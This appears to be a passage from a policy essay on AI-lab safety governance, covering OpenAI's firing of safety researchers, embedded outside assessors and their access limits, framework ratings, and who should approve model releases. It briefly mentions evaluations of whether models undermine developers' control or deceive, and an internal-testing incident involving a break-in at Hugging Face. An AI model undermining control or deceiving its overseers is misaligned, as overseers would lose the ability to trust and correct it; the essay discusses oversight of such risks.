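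The three researchers then published a letter about their dismissal, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The researchers also warned that safety workers would now be afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

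Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. That job requires sharing sensitive information, so an employer could see a leak in what the employee considered cooperation. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but a ban on retaliation gives employees little protection if the employer alone decides whether a dismissal was retaliation. An investigator who reported to the Safety and Security Committee would be more credible, provided the committee published at least the conclusion.

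Other employees have made their concerns public by resigning. In September, the researcher Coxon left Anthropic after three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. Coxon's resignation letter got more than 100 million views on X within days. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the letter led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same bill. Few internal complaints could have such an effect, but a person who resigns can no longer watch the company from the inside.

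### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside assessors depend on the developer for access, though not for their careers. In mid-2025, OpenAI was giving outside groups early versions of its models to test, but it had the final say over what its system cards reported from their tests, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

In September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that executives ignored a warning, since the company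 has no flaw to patch before the finding is published.

The first agreements came on 16 November, with the four organisations listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
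| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

The nonprofit Transluce published its conditions in detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also examine selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused.

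Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee gets the complete version, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly.

Under an additional restriction, Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

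Critics said this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

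The critics are right about the promise. Even Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. But the assessors will still see far more than outsiders normally do. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations and their planned work, though he had some doubts about Goodfire, whose role looked to him like contract work for OpenAI.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction on Transluce. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so the public might not learn of a similar danger from Transluce's report. The committee would learn of it, so the outcome would depend on whether the directors acted.

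Reviewers under Anthropic's formal procedure for external review have more freedom to publish than the assessors at OpenAI, including criticism of how Anthropic treats them. They also can't come from teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for income and reputation. But they mainly assess a report that Anthropic wrote, whereas the assessors at OpenAI can look for problems in the underlying records. A company could combine the two approaches by letting a body such as the Trust choose assessors who then examine its systems.

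### What the ratings measure

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' arrangements with the EU code under six headings, including decision-making, audit and oversight. It found that five companies had frameworks and that the three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had none. Anthropic and OpenAI had procedures for staff to report problems, while Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks did not mention any.

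Z.ai lacked a framework but had a useful written policy of promptly telling a regulator if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. The institute found no written requirement at OpenAI to notify any outside body in that situation.

The comparison also shows how quickly such ratings can become misleading. It cited version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and listed Google's three councils as approvers of response plans, although Google DeepMind had removed them in version 3.0 two months earlier. Readers who missed the version number could have thought Google still promised this arrangement. In one place, the comparison also split the Responsibility and Safety Council into two bodies.

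Ratings like these, including those in the 2025 study that scored frameworks on risk governance, mostly measure what companies have written. A company's score may not reflect whether it follows its own rules or how carefully it makes decisions in private.

To measure compliance, someone would have to look for dated evidence that the company kept each promise. For Astra, that would mean checking when the advisory group made its recommendation, what conditions it attached and who accepted them. METR did part of this when it reviewed Anthropic's reports and compared the company's public conclusions with private evidence, but it tested the quality of the reasoning more than whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

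Anthropic has also promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review will focus on procedure, not outcomes, and the policy doesn't promise to publish the result.

### Should executives have the last word?

Those who want to limit executives' power argue that whoever has the most to gain from a release shouldn't decide on it. Chief executives answer to investors, compete with other companies and may have announced a launch date before the final tests are finished. Even if they sincerely believe a model is safe, they may accept weak evidence too readily. This is why the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI's leadership to lose the power to override the company's safety advisers.

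The case for letting executives decide is also strong. They can act within hours and have technical staff around them, and everyone knows whom to blame if the decision is theirs alone. Directors have other jobs and often depend on the company's own briefings. Outside assessors may know more than directors about AI, but they don't run the company and may not understand how a delay affects its other work.

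Speed matters much more when stopping a model than when releasing one. During the Hugging Face incident, waiting for a board meeting could have let the harm spread. A company usually has no comparable need to release a model immediately, although defenders may sometimes need one quickly to fix a dangerous flaw. OpenAI's monitoring rule already partly reflects this difference.

A company could let any one of several people stop a model's release but require more than one to approve it. The chief executive would still make the ordinary decisions and answer for them. But if the safety council objected in writing, the release would also need consent from a board committee that had read the objection and could question the staff who wrote it.

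This would take time, and a competitor might launch first. Advisers could also object too often, since they would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a useful product. The company could limit both problems by giving the committee a week to decide and publishing how often it sided with the advisers and how often with the chief executive. If it sided with the chief executive every time, the directors would have to explain why.
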